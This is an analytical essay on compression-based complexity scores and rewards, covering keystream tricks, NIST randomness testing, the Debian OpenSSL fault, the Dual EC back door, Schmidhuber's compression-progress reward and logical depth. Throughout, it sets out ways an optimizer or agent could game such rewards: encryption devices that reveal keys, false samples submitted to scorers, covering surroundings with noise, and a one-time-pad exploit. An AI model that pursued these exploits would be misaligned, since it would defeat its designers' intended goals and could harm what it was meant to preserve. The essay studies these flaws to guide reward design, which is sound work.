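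An optimizer that could choose the benchmark's sequences could make the test impossible to do well on. Programs can use Python's standard library without its code counting toward their length, and the library includes a hash function that expands a seed to any length. A program of about 80 characters can use this function to print 128 random-looking bytes from a secret 128-bit seed. No model could find the program without breaking the hash function or guessing the seed.

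### A rival paid to compress

The designer of a scorer could combine the two set-ups by rewarding a second AI, as capable as the first, for compressing whatever the first one produces. The second AI submits a program, and the scorer runs it within a time limit to check that it prints the file. The program's length becomes the first AI's score, and the second AI gets a larger reward for a shorter program. If the second AI finds no program shorter than the file, the score is the file's length.

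A capable rival would catch much more than a fixed compressor does. It could find the rule behind Zenil and colleagues' graph or solve for the constants of a linear congruential generator. If the optimizer built its file to defeat a known compressor, the rival could run the same loop. Breaking NumPy's default generator could take up to 20,000 processor hours, so the rival would have to decide whether the payment justified the work.

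If the optimizer used ChaCha20 with a random key, a rival that knows this and understands the cipher equally well can write the whole program except for the 32-byte key, which it still has to find. Making the rival more capable helps only if it finds a weakness in the cipher.

The rival is more likely to guess the optimizer's key if the key isn't truly random. Suppose both are copies of the same language model, and the optimizer makes up a key by writing digits that seem random. The rival can run the model many times with the same instructions and try the keys that come up most often. This doesn't help if the optimizer takes its key from a hardware source of random bits.

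The designer could also give the rival a complete record of the optimizer's work, including every random bit it used. Even a much weaker rival could then copy the key from the record and submit a program of under 5,000 bits that generates the megabyte keystream. The record would have to be complete, though, because an optimizer with even 256 unrecorded random bits could keep its key secret.

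## Random number testing and deterministic generators that pass

Engineers who test random number generators have faced this problem for decades. A cryptographic key is unsafe if an attacker can predict the random bits used to make it, so testers have to judge how predictable a generator's output is, often from little more than a sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two main documents on such testing. SP 800-22 describes tests of whether output looks random. SP 800-90B describes how to estimate the unpredictability of a physical noise source and requires the designer to explain how the source works.

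### Tests of the output

SP 800-22 contains 15 tests. Each measures a property of a bit string and calculates a p-value, which is the probability that coin flips would give a result at least as extreme. A p-value below 0.01 usually counts as a failure. The simplest test counts the 1s. A million coin flips give 500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so a string of that length fails if its count is off by more than about 1,288. The string 0101... passes this test but fails another that counts how often the bit changes. Other tests look for periodic patterns, overused short patterns and compressibility.

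Each test is an efficient scorer, so the output of a secure cipher passes about as often as coin flips do. Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warn in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator and that testing cannot replace cryptanalysis. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators, and the revision is still under way. *Testing the tests* supports the revision by listing imprecise constants, faulty examples and software bugs in the current version.

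Physical noise does worse on these tests than a cipher's output. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018) explain in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B) that most noise sources are somewhat biased or have dependent bits, so they almost always fail tests like those in SP 800-22. A source that nobody can predict well may therefore fail tests that a cipher passes, even if the tester has the cipher's key.

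### A compression-based entropy estimate

SP 800-90B measures unpredictability by min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome:

H = −log₂ (probability of the most likely outcome)

A fair coin has a min-entropy of one bit per flip, and a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time has about 0.51. For a source whose samples may depend on each other, the testing laboratory runs up to ten estimators on at least a million samples and keeps the lowest result. One of them, the compression estimate, builds on a test by Ueli Maurer that is also part of SP 800-22. For a million bits, it works as follows:

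1. Cut the bits into 166,666 blocks of six bits. Each block has one of 64 possible values.
2. Go through the first 1,000 blocks and note where each value last occurred.
3. For each of the other 165,666 blocks, record the distance D back to the last block with the same value, and update the note.
4. Average log₂ D over these blocks. This is roughly the number of bits a compressor would need to point back to the earlier copy.
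5. Subtract a margin for chance, to get the lower end X′ of a 99 percent confidence interval.
6. Imagine a source whose most common block has probability p and whose other 63 blocks are equally likely. Find the p for which this source would give X′ on average:

   X′ = G(p) + 63·G((1−p)/63)

   where G(z) is the contribution of a block with probability z.
7. Report −log₂(p)/6 as the min-entropy per bit, or 1 if no p fits.

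For coin flips, the average in step 4 is about 5.218 and the margin is about 0.006. The correct p is 1/64, or about 0.016, which makes all blocks equally likely. The average is highest at this value and falls very slowly as p moves away from it, so subtracting even this small margin raises the estimated p to about 0.029. The resulting entropy estimate is roughly 0.85 bits per bit instead of 1. Kim, Guyot and Kim (2020), in *On the Efficient Estimation of Min-Entropy*, attribute the estimator's low results to this margin and to the assumption in step 6, which picks the least favourable source that fits the data.

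Cipher output gets the same result. In *Observations on NIST SP 800-90B entropy estimators*, Aslan, Doğanaksoy and colleagues (2025) ran the ten estimators on 1,000 strings of AES output, each a million bits long. The compression estimate averaged 0.8535, and the other nine averaged between 0.91 and 0.998. In *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments*, Hill and Jackson (2019) tested a million strings of the same length from the AES-based generator in Intel processors, and the median of each string's lowest estimate was about 0.853.

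Aslan and colleagues used AES output as their example of a full-entropy source, which is a reasonable way to check the estimators' arithmetic. But the estimators never use the key, so their results would be the same if the key were public. For a million bits of ChaCha20 output under the all-zero key that Nir and Langley publish, the compression estimate would be around 850,000 bits of min-entropy, although anyone who tries that key can predict every bit. With a random secret key, the true min-entropy would be at most 256 bits.

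The estimator gives conservative values for sources with simple statistical defects, but not for a deterministic generator whose output has no such defects. For the coin that lands on one side 70 percent of the time, Aslan and colleagues got an average of 0.32 bits per flip, well below the true 0.51.

### The Debian OpenSSL fault

In September 2006, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, released a modified copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL. A Debian maintainer had disabled this line in two places:

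    MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

The line mixes the contents of a buffer into the generator's internal state. A memory-checking tool had warned that OpenSSL was using uninitialized memory. In one of the two places the line appeared, it mixed in the existing contents of the output buffer, which OpenSSL could safely do without. In the other, it mixed in all the seed data, including random bits from the operating system. After the change, OpenSSL still collected this data but ignored its contents.

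Almost the only input that still varied was the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program. OpenSSL mixed it in separately so that two copies of a program would not produce the same output. Process numbers went no higher than 32,767 by default, so a given program could produce only about 32,768 different keys (15 bits of entropy) for each key type, key length and kind of processor. An attacker could generate all of them in advance.

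*New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), Debian's advisory of May 13, 2008, credits Luciano Bello with discovering the fault and traces it to Debian's change to the OpenSSL code. The faulty code had been in circulation for about 20 months by then. The keys at risk included those Debian users relied on for remote logins and web server certificates. Debian distributed blacklists of the weak keys so administrators could find and replace them.

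Tests on a single stream would not have revealed the fault, because OpenSSL still passed its internal state through a cryptographic hash function, which made each of the 32,767 possible streams look random on its own.

Comparing many streams could have exposed the flaw in Debian's OpenSSL. SP 800-90B includes a restart test, which restarts a source 1,000 times and collects 1,000 samples each time. Sönmez Turan and colleagues explain that a single long sequence can give too high an entropy estimate if the sequences after restarts are related. If a laboratory had applied this test to the output of Debian's OpenSSL, with a random process number for each restart, about 15 pairs of restarts would have produced identical output. One of the ten estimators detects long repeated stretches, and a single repeated run of 1,000 bits would have cut its estimate to about 0.04 bits of entropy per bit. The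 generator would have failed because that is less than half the initial estimate.

However, Linux normally assigns process numbers in increasing order, so a laboratory that restarted the program 1,000 times in a row on one machine would probably have seen no repeats. To be sure of catching the fault this way, the tester would have had to suspect that process numbers mattered. Anyone who knew that they did could generate all 32,767 streams and compare them with the output, which is how a blacklist works.

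### Dual EC

The Debian fault was an accident in one copy of a program, whereas Dual EC was a generator in a NIST standard whose published design left room for a deliberate back door. Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Computing sP, the sum of s copies of a point P, is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to recover s from P and sP on a well-chosen curve.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If s is the generator's secret state and φ(A) is the first coordinate of a point A, each step computes

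r = φ(sP)
output = φ(rQ), without its top 16 bits
next state = φ(rP)

In their 2007 slides *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that some number e must satisfy eQ = P for the standard's points P and Q, and that the standard did not explain where Q came from. Whoever chose the points could have picked e first and computed one point from the other.

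Someone who knows e can attack the generator in four steps:

1. Take one output of 30 bytes and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them are first coordinates of points on the curve.
2. Multiply each such point A by e. For the right candidate, A is rQ, so eA = r(eQ) = rP. (A point and its mirror image share a first coordinate, so the sign does not matter.)
3. Take φ(eA), which is the generator's next state.
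4. Compute the next output from each candidate state and compare it with two more bytes of the real output, which rules out nearly all the wrong ones.

Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that an attacker who knows e, the number relating the points P and Q, can predict later output from 32 bytes. Computing e from P and Q takes around 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve with the best published methods for ordinary computers. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone knows e for the points in the standard.

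According to Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Dual EC's output had a small bias, though too small to make the generator unusable. A test designed for Dual EC could exploit this bias, so the generator didn't meet the strict definition of pseudorandomness. But removing the bias would not have removed the back door, since the secret number e works whether or not the output is biased. NIST recommended against using Dual EC in September 2013, as Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reports, and dropped it from the standard in 2015.

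Someone who knows the number e could also compress a megabyte of Dual EC output to its first 32 bytes or so plus a short program, without learning the original seed. A scorer with e would therefore give such a file a low complexity score, but without e it would rate the file near the maximum. A scorer's designer might like every optimizer to use a generator with a back door, but an optimizer can use ChaCha20, which has no known back door.

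### Inspecting the source

Besides output tests, SP 800-90B requires the designer to document how the noise source works, where its unpredictability comes from and why it can deliver the claimed entropy. The laboratory then runs the estimators on raw samples, taken before any cryptographic processing. It accepts the lowest of the designer's figure and its own estimates, so a sample that scores well cannot raise the result above the designer's figure. Sönmez Turan and colleagues add that the estimators "should not replace in-depth analysis of noise sources".

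Many designs pass the raw samples through a hash function or cipher to even them out, a step the standard calls conditioning. Conditioning is deterministic, so it cannot add entropy, and an input with 256 bits of entropy gives an output with at most 256. For approved functions, the laboratory calculates the output's entropy from the input's instead of running the estimators on the output. A cipher that encrypts a counter under a known key has no entropy in its input, so it is credited with none, although its output would pass the SP 800-22 tests.

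NIST is moving further in this direction. Its 2022 decision on SP 800-22 also announced that later revisions of the SP 800-90 series would emphasise stochastic models, which describe mathematically how a physical process produces its bits. SP 800-90B has not changed since January 2018. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) announced SP 800-90C, which specifies how to combine noise sources with deterministic generators. In the same month, NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) opened a revision of SP 800-90A, the standard for deterministic generators.

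A complexity scorer could do the same. Given the optimizer's program and a complete record of its inputs, like the one suggested earlier for a rival compressor, it could rerun the program and compare the output with the file. A match proves that the file has a short description, which no efficient test of a keystream could show.

Inspection can prove that a file is simple, but a claim that it is not simple is much harder to check. If an optimizer submits a file as a recording of physical noise, rerunning the device will produce different noise whether or not the claim is true. The file could be a keystream that the optimizer generated earlier. The claim therefore depends on a physical argument and on trust that the device produced the file.

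Hill and Jackson warn that cryptographic processing in the stage that turns a physical signal into bits can conceal a failed noise source and lead the estimators to overrate it. Guidance from August 2020, described in *SP 800-90B Refinements*, requires manufacturers to justify why processing at this stage would not hide such failures. Some noise sources use simpler processing and XOR the outputs of many ring oscillators, which are circuits that switch back and forth at a nearly fixed rate. With enough oscillators, Hill and Jackson expect the result to look statistically excellent even if every one is fully deterministic.

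An inspection can also stop too early. Raw samples of the seed data on a Debian machine would have been fine, because the fault was in the code that should have used them. To find the fault, an inspector had to follow the data from the noise source to the finished key. With Dual EC, reading all the code would show that e exists but not whether anyone knows it, so the inspector also needed to know how P and Q were chosen.

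The standard also presumes that the designer makes a "good-faith effort" to build a sound source, and it lets the designer collect the test samples alone, with a signed statement that the collection followed the documented procedure. An optimizer that gains from a high score has a reason to submit false samples, so the scorer would have to record the random inputs itself as they enter the optimizer's program, or supply them and block every other source of randomness.

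## A reward for compression progress and a key revealed later

Compression-based scores reward random-looking data. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for getting better at compressing what it has already seen, which gives such data no credit. Encrypted zeros produce no reward while the key is secret, but they produce a large one if the key is revealed later.

### The reward

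The agent stores everything it observes and does. Let h be this stored history, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to reproduce h, including the length of p itself. When the agent's learning algorithm replaces an old compressor with a new one, the agent receives

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls this the number of saved bits and stresses that both compressors must work on the same history. A separate part of the agent, the controller, selects the actions with the highest expected reward. It therefore seeks observations that the compressor cannot shorten yet but will soon learn to shorten.

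The reward for compression progress corrects a fault in an earlier design. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded agents for their prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a screen of static, where its errors never shrink. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) compares an agent in a dark room with one watching white noise. The agent in the dark room soon compresses its observations almost completely, while the other never compresses its own at all, so neither makes further progress.

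Schmidhuber hoped that the same drive would lead an agent to science, art, music and humour. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short piece of code that shortens every record of a falling apple. A good joke connects familiar ideas so that they take less space to store together than apart. He presented the theory on October 3, 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, mentions caricaturists who capture a famous face in a few lines as one of his examples.

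### A device that encrypts zeros

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the question period. By his account, Schmidhuber had recommended compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky replied that an agent could better achieve this goal by building a device that encrypts regular streams of 0s and 1s with a random key and then reveals the key.

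Suppose the device draws a 128-bit key and prints a million encrypted zeros. No fast compressor can shorten the output of a sound cipher, so the history grows by a million bits. Then the device displays the key, which adds 128 more. The agent can now replace the stream with a program that contains the cipher, a loop and the key. If the code takes 4,000 bits, the reward is

1,000,128 − 4,128 = 996,000 bits

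The device draws a new key and starts again. The compressor already contains the cipher, so the second stream shrinks to its 128-bit key and a few dozen bits of bookkeeping, and the reward is almost exactly a million bits. At 100,000 bits per second, the rate at which Schmidhuber estimates a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input, each round takes ten seconds. Discovering a new law of nature that let the compressor shorten a megabyte of measurements by a tenth would earn 800,000 bits, less than the reward for one round.

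Hardly anything could earn more. Let a_t be the number of bits that the old compressor needs for the observations that arrive at step t. The code length of the history rises by a_t when they arrive and falls by the reward when the compressor improves. For an agent that starts with an empty history and a very small compressor, adding up all the steps gives

total reward ≈ (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T) − (final code length of the history)

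The total reward is largest when every observation looks random on arrival and the whole history later turns out to have a short description. Since the compressor can always store a new bit unchanged, an agent can earn at most about one bit of reward per bit observed, and the device yields more than 0.999. White noise and the dark room both yield almost no reward, because white noise never becomes compressible and the dark room is almost fully compressible from the start. Real experiments yield something in between, because some of their data are predictable from the start and some are noise that no theory will remove.

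The device has to draw the key itself because the agent's history includes its own actions. If the agent chose the key, the compressor would have it before the stream began. The agent has to keep the key from its own compressor for only ten seconds, whereas the optimizer in the earlier examples hides a key from someone else's scorer. Coin flips would not work in place of the cipher. If the device printed a million of them and then repeated them, the agent would always have to store the first million in full.

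In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) published a version of the same objection and credited it to Steve Rayhawk. A generator stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits, and the agent gets access to the seed afterwards. This yields about n bits of compression progress, which the agent can make as large as it likes by increasing n. Looks adds that most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

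A learning agent could exploit the encryption device without understanding this argument. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010), an agent finds an easily learnable new pattern in every red box and noise in every blue one, so it only has to learn to open the next red box. The encryption device provides an endless supply of such patterns, so the agent would only have to learn to keep using it.

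### Why the exploit needs a limited compressor

A compressor with unlimited computing power would gain almost nothing from the key, because it could find the key by brute force from slightly more than 128 bits of the stream. It would then predict the rest of the stream and the key itself. Each stream would compress to about 128 bits both before and after the key is revealed, so the agent would earn a reward only for learning the cipher's code in the first round.

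Looks reaches the same conclusion for any agent that measures a program only by its length. Such an agent can store a short opening stretch of the stream and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that stretch, so knowing the seed would not shorten the program any further.

An agent with limited computing power can write that program too, but it cannot finish running it. Schmidhuber's procedure evaluates each new compressor on the stored history before giving any reward, so the agent gets none for this program. Even if the agent knows the cipher and the input, it has to store the stream in full until it gets the key. As Looks points out, compression progress is meant for this kind of agent, which cannot search through all the seeds.

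### Charging for effort

Schmidhuber also offers a version of C that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, much like the measure by Lu, Oliveira and Zimand. Suppose the scorer accepts the search program on this basis without running it. Not counting the code that both programs need, the total is about 270 bits for the search program, which stores 128 bits of the stream and takes about 2^138 steps, and about 150 bits for the program with the key. The reward for revealing the key is then about 120 bits instead of a million.

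The agent can get around this by using a longer key. With a 500,000-bit key and a stream of a million bits, the search program must store about the first 500,000 bits of the stream, and the logarithm of its running time adds another 500,000. The program with the key needs only the key's 500,000 bits, so revealing the key still earns about 500,000 bits. In general, an n-bit key gives a gain of about n bits under this measure, because the search program must store about n bits of the stream to single out one key among 2^n. Looks estimates a gain only logarithmic in n because it leaves out those stored bits.

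The designer could instead penalize the agent for the effort of learning, but this would make the device more attractive compared with science once the key is revealed. Schmidhuber expects a curious agent to lose interest in data that takes more effort to make compressible than other data would, so the penalty would discourage it from attacking ciphers. With the key, however, checking a million bits takes a few milliseconds, and few scientific discoveries take so little effort per bit saved.

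### Schmidhuber's own remarks

In his 2010 article, Schmidhuber concedes that a limited predictor will miss some patterns, and says the agent "will get discouraged from spending too much effort on creating those patterns". This answers the objection well when a cipher's key stays secret, since the agent never makes progress on the cipher's output, but it does not answer Yudkowsky, whose device makes the pattern easy to detect as soon as it reveals the key. Looks thanks Schmidhuber for helpful discussion but does not report a reply.

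An older design of Schmidhuber's is less vulnerable to this problem. In 1997 he built a system of two modules that propose experiments and bet against each other on the results. The winner takes the loser's stake as its reward. A module that had the key to a cipher could win bets on the next bit, but only until its opponent learned to refuse them. Since one module's gain is the other's loss, this trick cannot increase the system's total reward. The drawback is that a discovery earns no more reward once both modules have learned it, however much it improves their understanding of the world.

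### Refusing credit for self-made puzzles

A designer could refuse to reward progress on data that the agent produced itself, but this would also exclude much of what Schmidhuber wanted to encourage. In his theory, artists earn the reward by making objects with hidden regularities. His example is a drawing of a face based on a simple geometric grid, which he found after hundreds of failed attempts. The rule could also exclude the work of scientists, who build the apparatus that produces their data.

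The rule would also be easy to evade. The agent could pay someone else to run the device, or collect encrypted messages whose owners planned to publish the keys.

A more precise remedy is to include the device's internal workings in the agent's history. The history would then contain the key from the moment the device generated it, so the stream would add almost nothing to the compressed length when it arrived. But the designer would have to record the internal workings of every machine that the agent could build or persuade others to build.

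### Rewarding only what carries over to other data

A key to one encrypted stream is useless for compressing anything else, whereas a law of physics applies to data the agent has never seen. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, turn this difference into a reward. The designer sets aside a collection of audit data that the agent can neither choose nor inspect. If E_t is the average code length of the audit data under the agent's model after step t, the agent receives E_(t−1) − E_t at each step. The intermediate terms cancel, so that

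total reward = E_0 − E_T

This total has no arrival costs, because the audit data never grow. The encryption device earns nothing under it.

Mittal and Gupta tested the reward on a network that learned puzzles about coloured grids. It could practise on 24 types of puzzle with a learnable rule and 8 types that were pure noise. With the audit reward, it spent 22 percent of its practice on noise, compared with 50 percent when the reward was its prediction error. Accuracy differed less, at 38.7 percent with the audit reward, 33.8 percent with prediction error, and 37.6 percent with puzzles chosen at random. In a separate test, the agent's measured progress on data it had selected for itself was about 40 times its progress on the audit data.

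The guarantee depends on deducting losses as well as rewarding gains. When Mittal and Gupta ignored the losses, an agent could collect reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. The scorer must also keep the audit data secret, and even the scores can reveal information about them. An attacker that saw only the scores made 8,000 queries against an audit set of 200 items. In all 20 runs, its apparent progress exceeded its real progress by far more than the theory allows for a set that the agent has not overfitted. Drawing fresh samples from the set for each score, or rounding the scores, kept the excess within the limit.

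The reward also has two drawbacks that Schmidhuber's version avoids. It runs out, because the total cannot exceed the improvement still possible on the audit data. The designer also has to decide in advance which data matter, since discoveries about anything else are not rewarded. Looks proposes a similar compromise, in which the designer gives weight to data such as books and pictures of faces and none to pseudorandom streams, and calls it less elegant but perhaps more practical.

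### Predicting the next drop

An agent seeking compression progress must decide where to look for it before doing the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress can guide that choice. They plot K^r(x), the time-bounded complexity of x with a limit of r steps, against r. The curve starts near the length of x and drops wherever extra running time allows a shorter program. They want to know how likely another drop is after the curve has been flat for a while.

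For a string of n bits, they find that

Pr[another drop] = 2^(−s + O(log n))

where s measures the time since the last drop. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. The unit of s is unusual, however. If the last drop came at BB(m) steps and the agent has followed the curve up to BB(t) steps, then s = t − m. Here BB(k), the Busy Beaver function, is the longest time that any k-bit program runs before it halts. It grows faster than any computable function, so even a small s can stand for an unimaginably long wait.

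The result also depends on how the world produces strings. The formula holds if all strings of the same length are equally likely, or if they are outputs of randomly chosen programs. For random programs, if the current code length exceeds t by a large number g, the chance of another drop is about g times higher than for equally likely strings, and the expected saving is about g²/4 times larger. If slow programs are also less likely than fast ones, the chance of another drop is close to zero.

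To test the idea at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every short program in three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The largest set had about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. But none of these programs was long enough to contain a 128-bit key, so the experiments could not include anything like the encryption device.

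Encrypted zeros look unremarkable on the curve as they define it. K^r does not count the time it takes to find a program, and the program containing the key runs in a few million steps. The curve therefore falls from a million bits to a few thousand at a few million steps and then stays flat.

An agent without the key can't see this curve and can only track the length of its own best description against the effort it has spent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also apply their analysis to such records, with training steps or reasoning steps in place of running time. Their conference slides, in *Position*, label the axis "Runtime / Effort". Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the ideal curve. With encrypted zeros, the learner's best description stays almost a million bits above that curve until the key arrives, then drops to it at once.

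A rule that favours recent progress would rate the stream lower the longer the agent waited for the key, and lowest just before the largest drop in compressed length. Right after the drop, the rule would rank the stream as highly promising, although almost no further compression would be possible. If the device then started a new stream, the rule would send the agent back to the device.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that late drops can happen, though rarely under their assumptions. They also say that an agent that knows an object's content can use different assumptions for it. An agent that built the device knows when the key will appear, so it has good reason to ignore the rule and wait.

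## Rewards for keeping or building complexity in the surroundings

Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for what it learns. Other designers want to reward an agent for the state of its surroundings, to give it a reason to preserve complex things. Whether this protects those things depends on what else scores high for complexity.

### A reward for visual complexity

Buckley and colleagues start from Elon Musk's example of an AI that wants only strawberries and levels cities to grow more of them. They argue that an agent rewarded for visual complexity would instead want to add to the structures around it. They reject Kolmogorov complexity as the measure because it ranks random noise above a living system, and they look for a measure that counts only regularities.

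Their scorer is an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder passes an image through many layers and squeezes it into 256 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from those numbers alone. Each layer of the encoder applies a set of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. The score adds up the entropy of all these maps:

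E = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k H(i, j, k)

Here i runs over the image's tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, j over the encoder's layers and k over the filters in a layer, while H is the entropy of one feature map. The agent's reward is

(E − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

where E_min is the lowest value so far and E_max is the highest value possible in theory.

The agent played a game built from the graphics and unit data of *Tiberian Sun*, a base-building strategy game. Before each battle it saw an enemy unit and chose a unit to send against it. If its choice was the more cost-effective of the two, the agent gained a square of terrain, and the program drew new buildings and units there. Otherwise the agent lost a square, and the program erased everything on it.

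Buckley and colleagues compared four rewards, all of which included a bonus for reaching the end of an episode, which required 10, 20 or 40 victories. One was the bonus alone. A "perfect" reward added 1 for each battle won and subtracted 1 for each battle lost. The other two depended on the picture after each battle, using either its visual complexity or its number of distinct pixel values. The researchers averaged 250 training runs for each reward. With visual complexity, the agent learned about as fast as with the perfect reward, and its lead over the bonus alone grew with the length of the episode. In the 40-victory episodes, the agent learned faster with the count of pixel values than with the bonus alone, but slower than with visual complexity.

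Buckley and colleagues then replaced the battles with cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The program turned each success into the same pictures of a growing base. In episodes of 50, 100 and 200 steps, rewarding visual complexity again worked about as well as the perfect reward, but rewarding the number of distinct pixel values worked better than either. They suspect that noise in the count made the agent explore more.

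In both experiments, the picture showed little more than how well the agent was doing. The program filled the terrain in a fixed order, so the scorer only had to give higher values to larger bases. The agent could choose units or push a cart but could not paint a pattern on the ground, so the experiments did not test whether it would game the score. They also did not test whether it would respect existing structures, because the only buildings at risk were its own.

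### Whether the score leaves out noise

Buckley and colleagues argue that their method excludes random noise. Random pixels contain too much information to fit through a bottleneck of 256 numbers, so the decoder cannot rebuild them, and a score that includes reconstruction accuracy would be lower for them. But the published formula has no term for reconstruction accuracy. It uses only the encoder's feature maps, which the network computes before the bottleneck. Accuracy affects the score only indirectly, because training used it to select the filters.

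Noise may therefore score very well. A filter responds in nearly the same way everywhere over plain terrain, so its feature map has low entropy. Random pixels make every patch different, which spreads the responses over a wide range and raises the entropy. Deeper layers could behave differently, because they combine larger areas and may average the noise away. Running the trained encoder on a single image of random pixels would show whether noise scores well, but Buckley and colleagues report no such test. An image filled with ChaCha20 output would get the same score as one filled with coin flips, since the encoder is an efficient scorer.

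If noise scores higher than buildings, an agent that could repaint its surroundings would have a reason to cover a city with static. The formula does not refer to the structures that were there before.

Maximising the count of distinct pixel values doesn't require a cipher. A tile has 262,144 pixels, and 24-bit colour offers about 16.8 million values, so a one-line loop that gives each pixel the next colour in numerical order reaches the maximum count of 262,144. Random pixels would score about 2,000 lower because some colours would repeat.

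A designer could fix the formula by subtracting the reconstruction error, so that random pixels lose points. The optimizer could then use a secret key to generate 256 random-looking numbers and feed them to the decoder. The decoder would turn them into the kind of image it had learned to rebuild, so the error would probably be small. One key would supply as many different tiles as needed. As with the strings built against a language model, the full set of tiles is simple only if it is much larger than the network.

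### Image generators rewarded for large files

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded a diffusion model for producing pictures with large file sizes in JPEG, the usual compressed format for photographs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a text prompt remains. All the pictures were 512 by 512 pixels. The training method treats each denoising step as a decision and makes the steps that led to larger files more likely. With enough training, the model stopped producing recognisable pictures and produced noise.

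The model could be trained without any information about how JPEG works, because the training method uses only the score. Raising the score may also have been easy, since a model that starts with noise only has to remove less of it.

A short seed determines each picture, as it does a keystream. Black and colleagues reuse the same prompt and random seed to show how pictures change during training. Anyone with the trained model, the prompt and the seed can therefore reproduce a picture exactly, but its score still depends on the size of the full JPEG file.

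*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a similar outcome with a different score, which is the distance between each picture and a copy that has been compressed to a quarter of its size and then decompressed. Rewarding a large distance produced pictures with more fine detail, but taking the training too far produced strong high-frequency texture with little recognisable content. This score rewards reconstruction error, whereas the repair suggested for Buckley and colleagues' formula would penalise it.

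These researchers all used file size as a test reward, not as a goal worth having. Black and colleagues chose it because it is simple to compute and hard to request in a prompt, and researchers still use it this way. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) includes JPEG file size among its test rewards and describes it as encouraging high-frequency detail. Such tests are good evidence of what happens when training pushes hard on a compression score. But a larger file counts as success in them, so they don't show an agent exploiting a reward that its designers believed in.

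### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that gives noise no credit. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines the logical depth of an object as the plausible number of computational steps in its history. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution. The formal version in his later article *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) has two parameters, a running time d and a significance s:

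x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps could itself be shortened by at least s bits

A program that could be much shorter contains unexplained coincidences, so Bennett treats it as a poor explanation of its output. An object is deep when every program that produces it quickly is a poor explanation in this sense.

A megabyte of zeros and a megabyte of coin flips are both shallow. A short loop prints the zeros quickly. A program that contains the whole file prints the coin flips quickly, and almost certainly no much shorter program can print them. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of π may be deep, since the only known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved it.

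A keystream is also shallow. The program of about 4,256 bits described earlier prints a megabyte of ChaCha20 output in about 15 million operations. Because its 256-bit key is random, a slower program could be at most about 4,000 bits shorter. At any significance level much above 4,000 bits, the keystream's depth is therefore at most 15 million operations, or about two per bit of the file. An exact depth score would correctly give it a low score, like a file of zeros or coin flips.

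Depth is also hard to produce quickly. Bennett's "slow growth law" states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process using chance can do so only with low probability. Copying a deep object adds almost no depth. An agent rewarded for exact depth therefore could not collect large rewards just by quickly generating lots of data.

### A proposal to maximise depth relative to human history

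*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a forum post from 2014, asks what goal one could safely give to an all-powerful optimizer. Its author wanted a goal that would keep human history going without a full specification of human values. Let h be a description of humanity up to now, u a description of the universe at some future time, and D(u) the depth of u. D(u/h) is the depth of u for someone who already has h, so a program that repeats information from h counts as compressible. The post proposed maximising

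f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

The score was expected to favour futures that build on human history, but it does the reverse. If human history h doesn't help compute the future u, D(u/h) equals D(u) and the score is 1. A future that makes good use of history scores lower.

A commenter called Manfred found a way to push the ratio much higher with a one-time pad, a cipher that XORs a message with an equal number of random bits. Bennett had described why this works. If x is deep and r is random, then r and the XOR of r and x are each shallow, but the pair is deep because x can be recovered from it. Human history is full of random detail, such as accidental variations in DNA. An optimizer could XOR the output of a deep but pointless computation with that detail and fill the universe with the result. The universe would look random, so D(u) would be small, but D(u/h) would be enormous.

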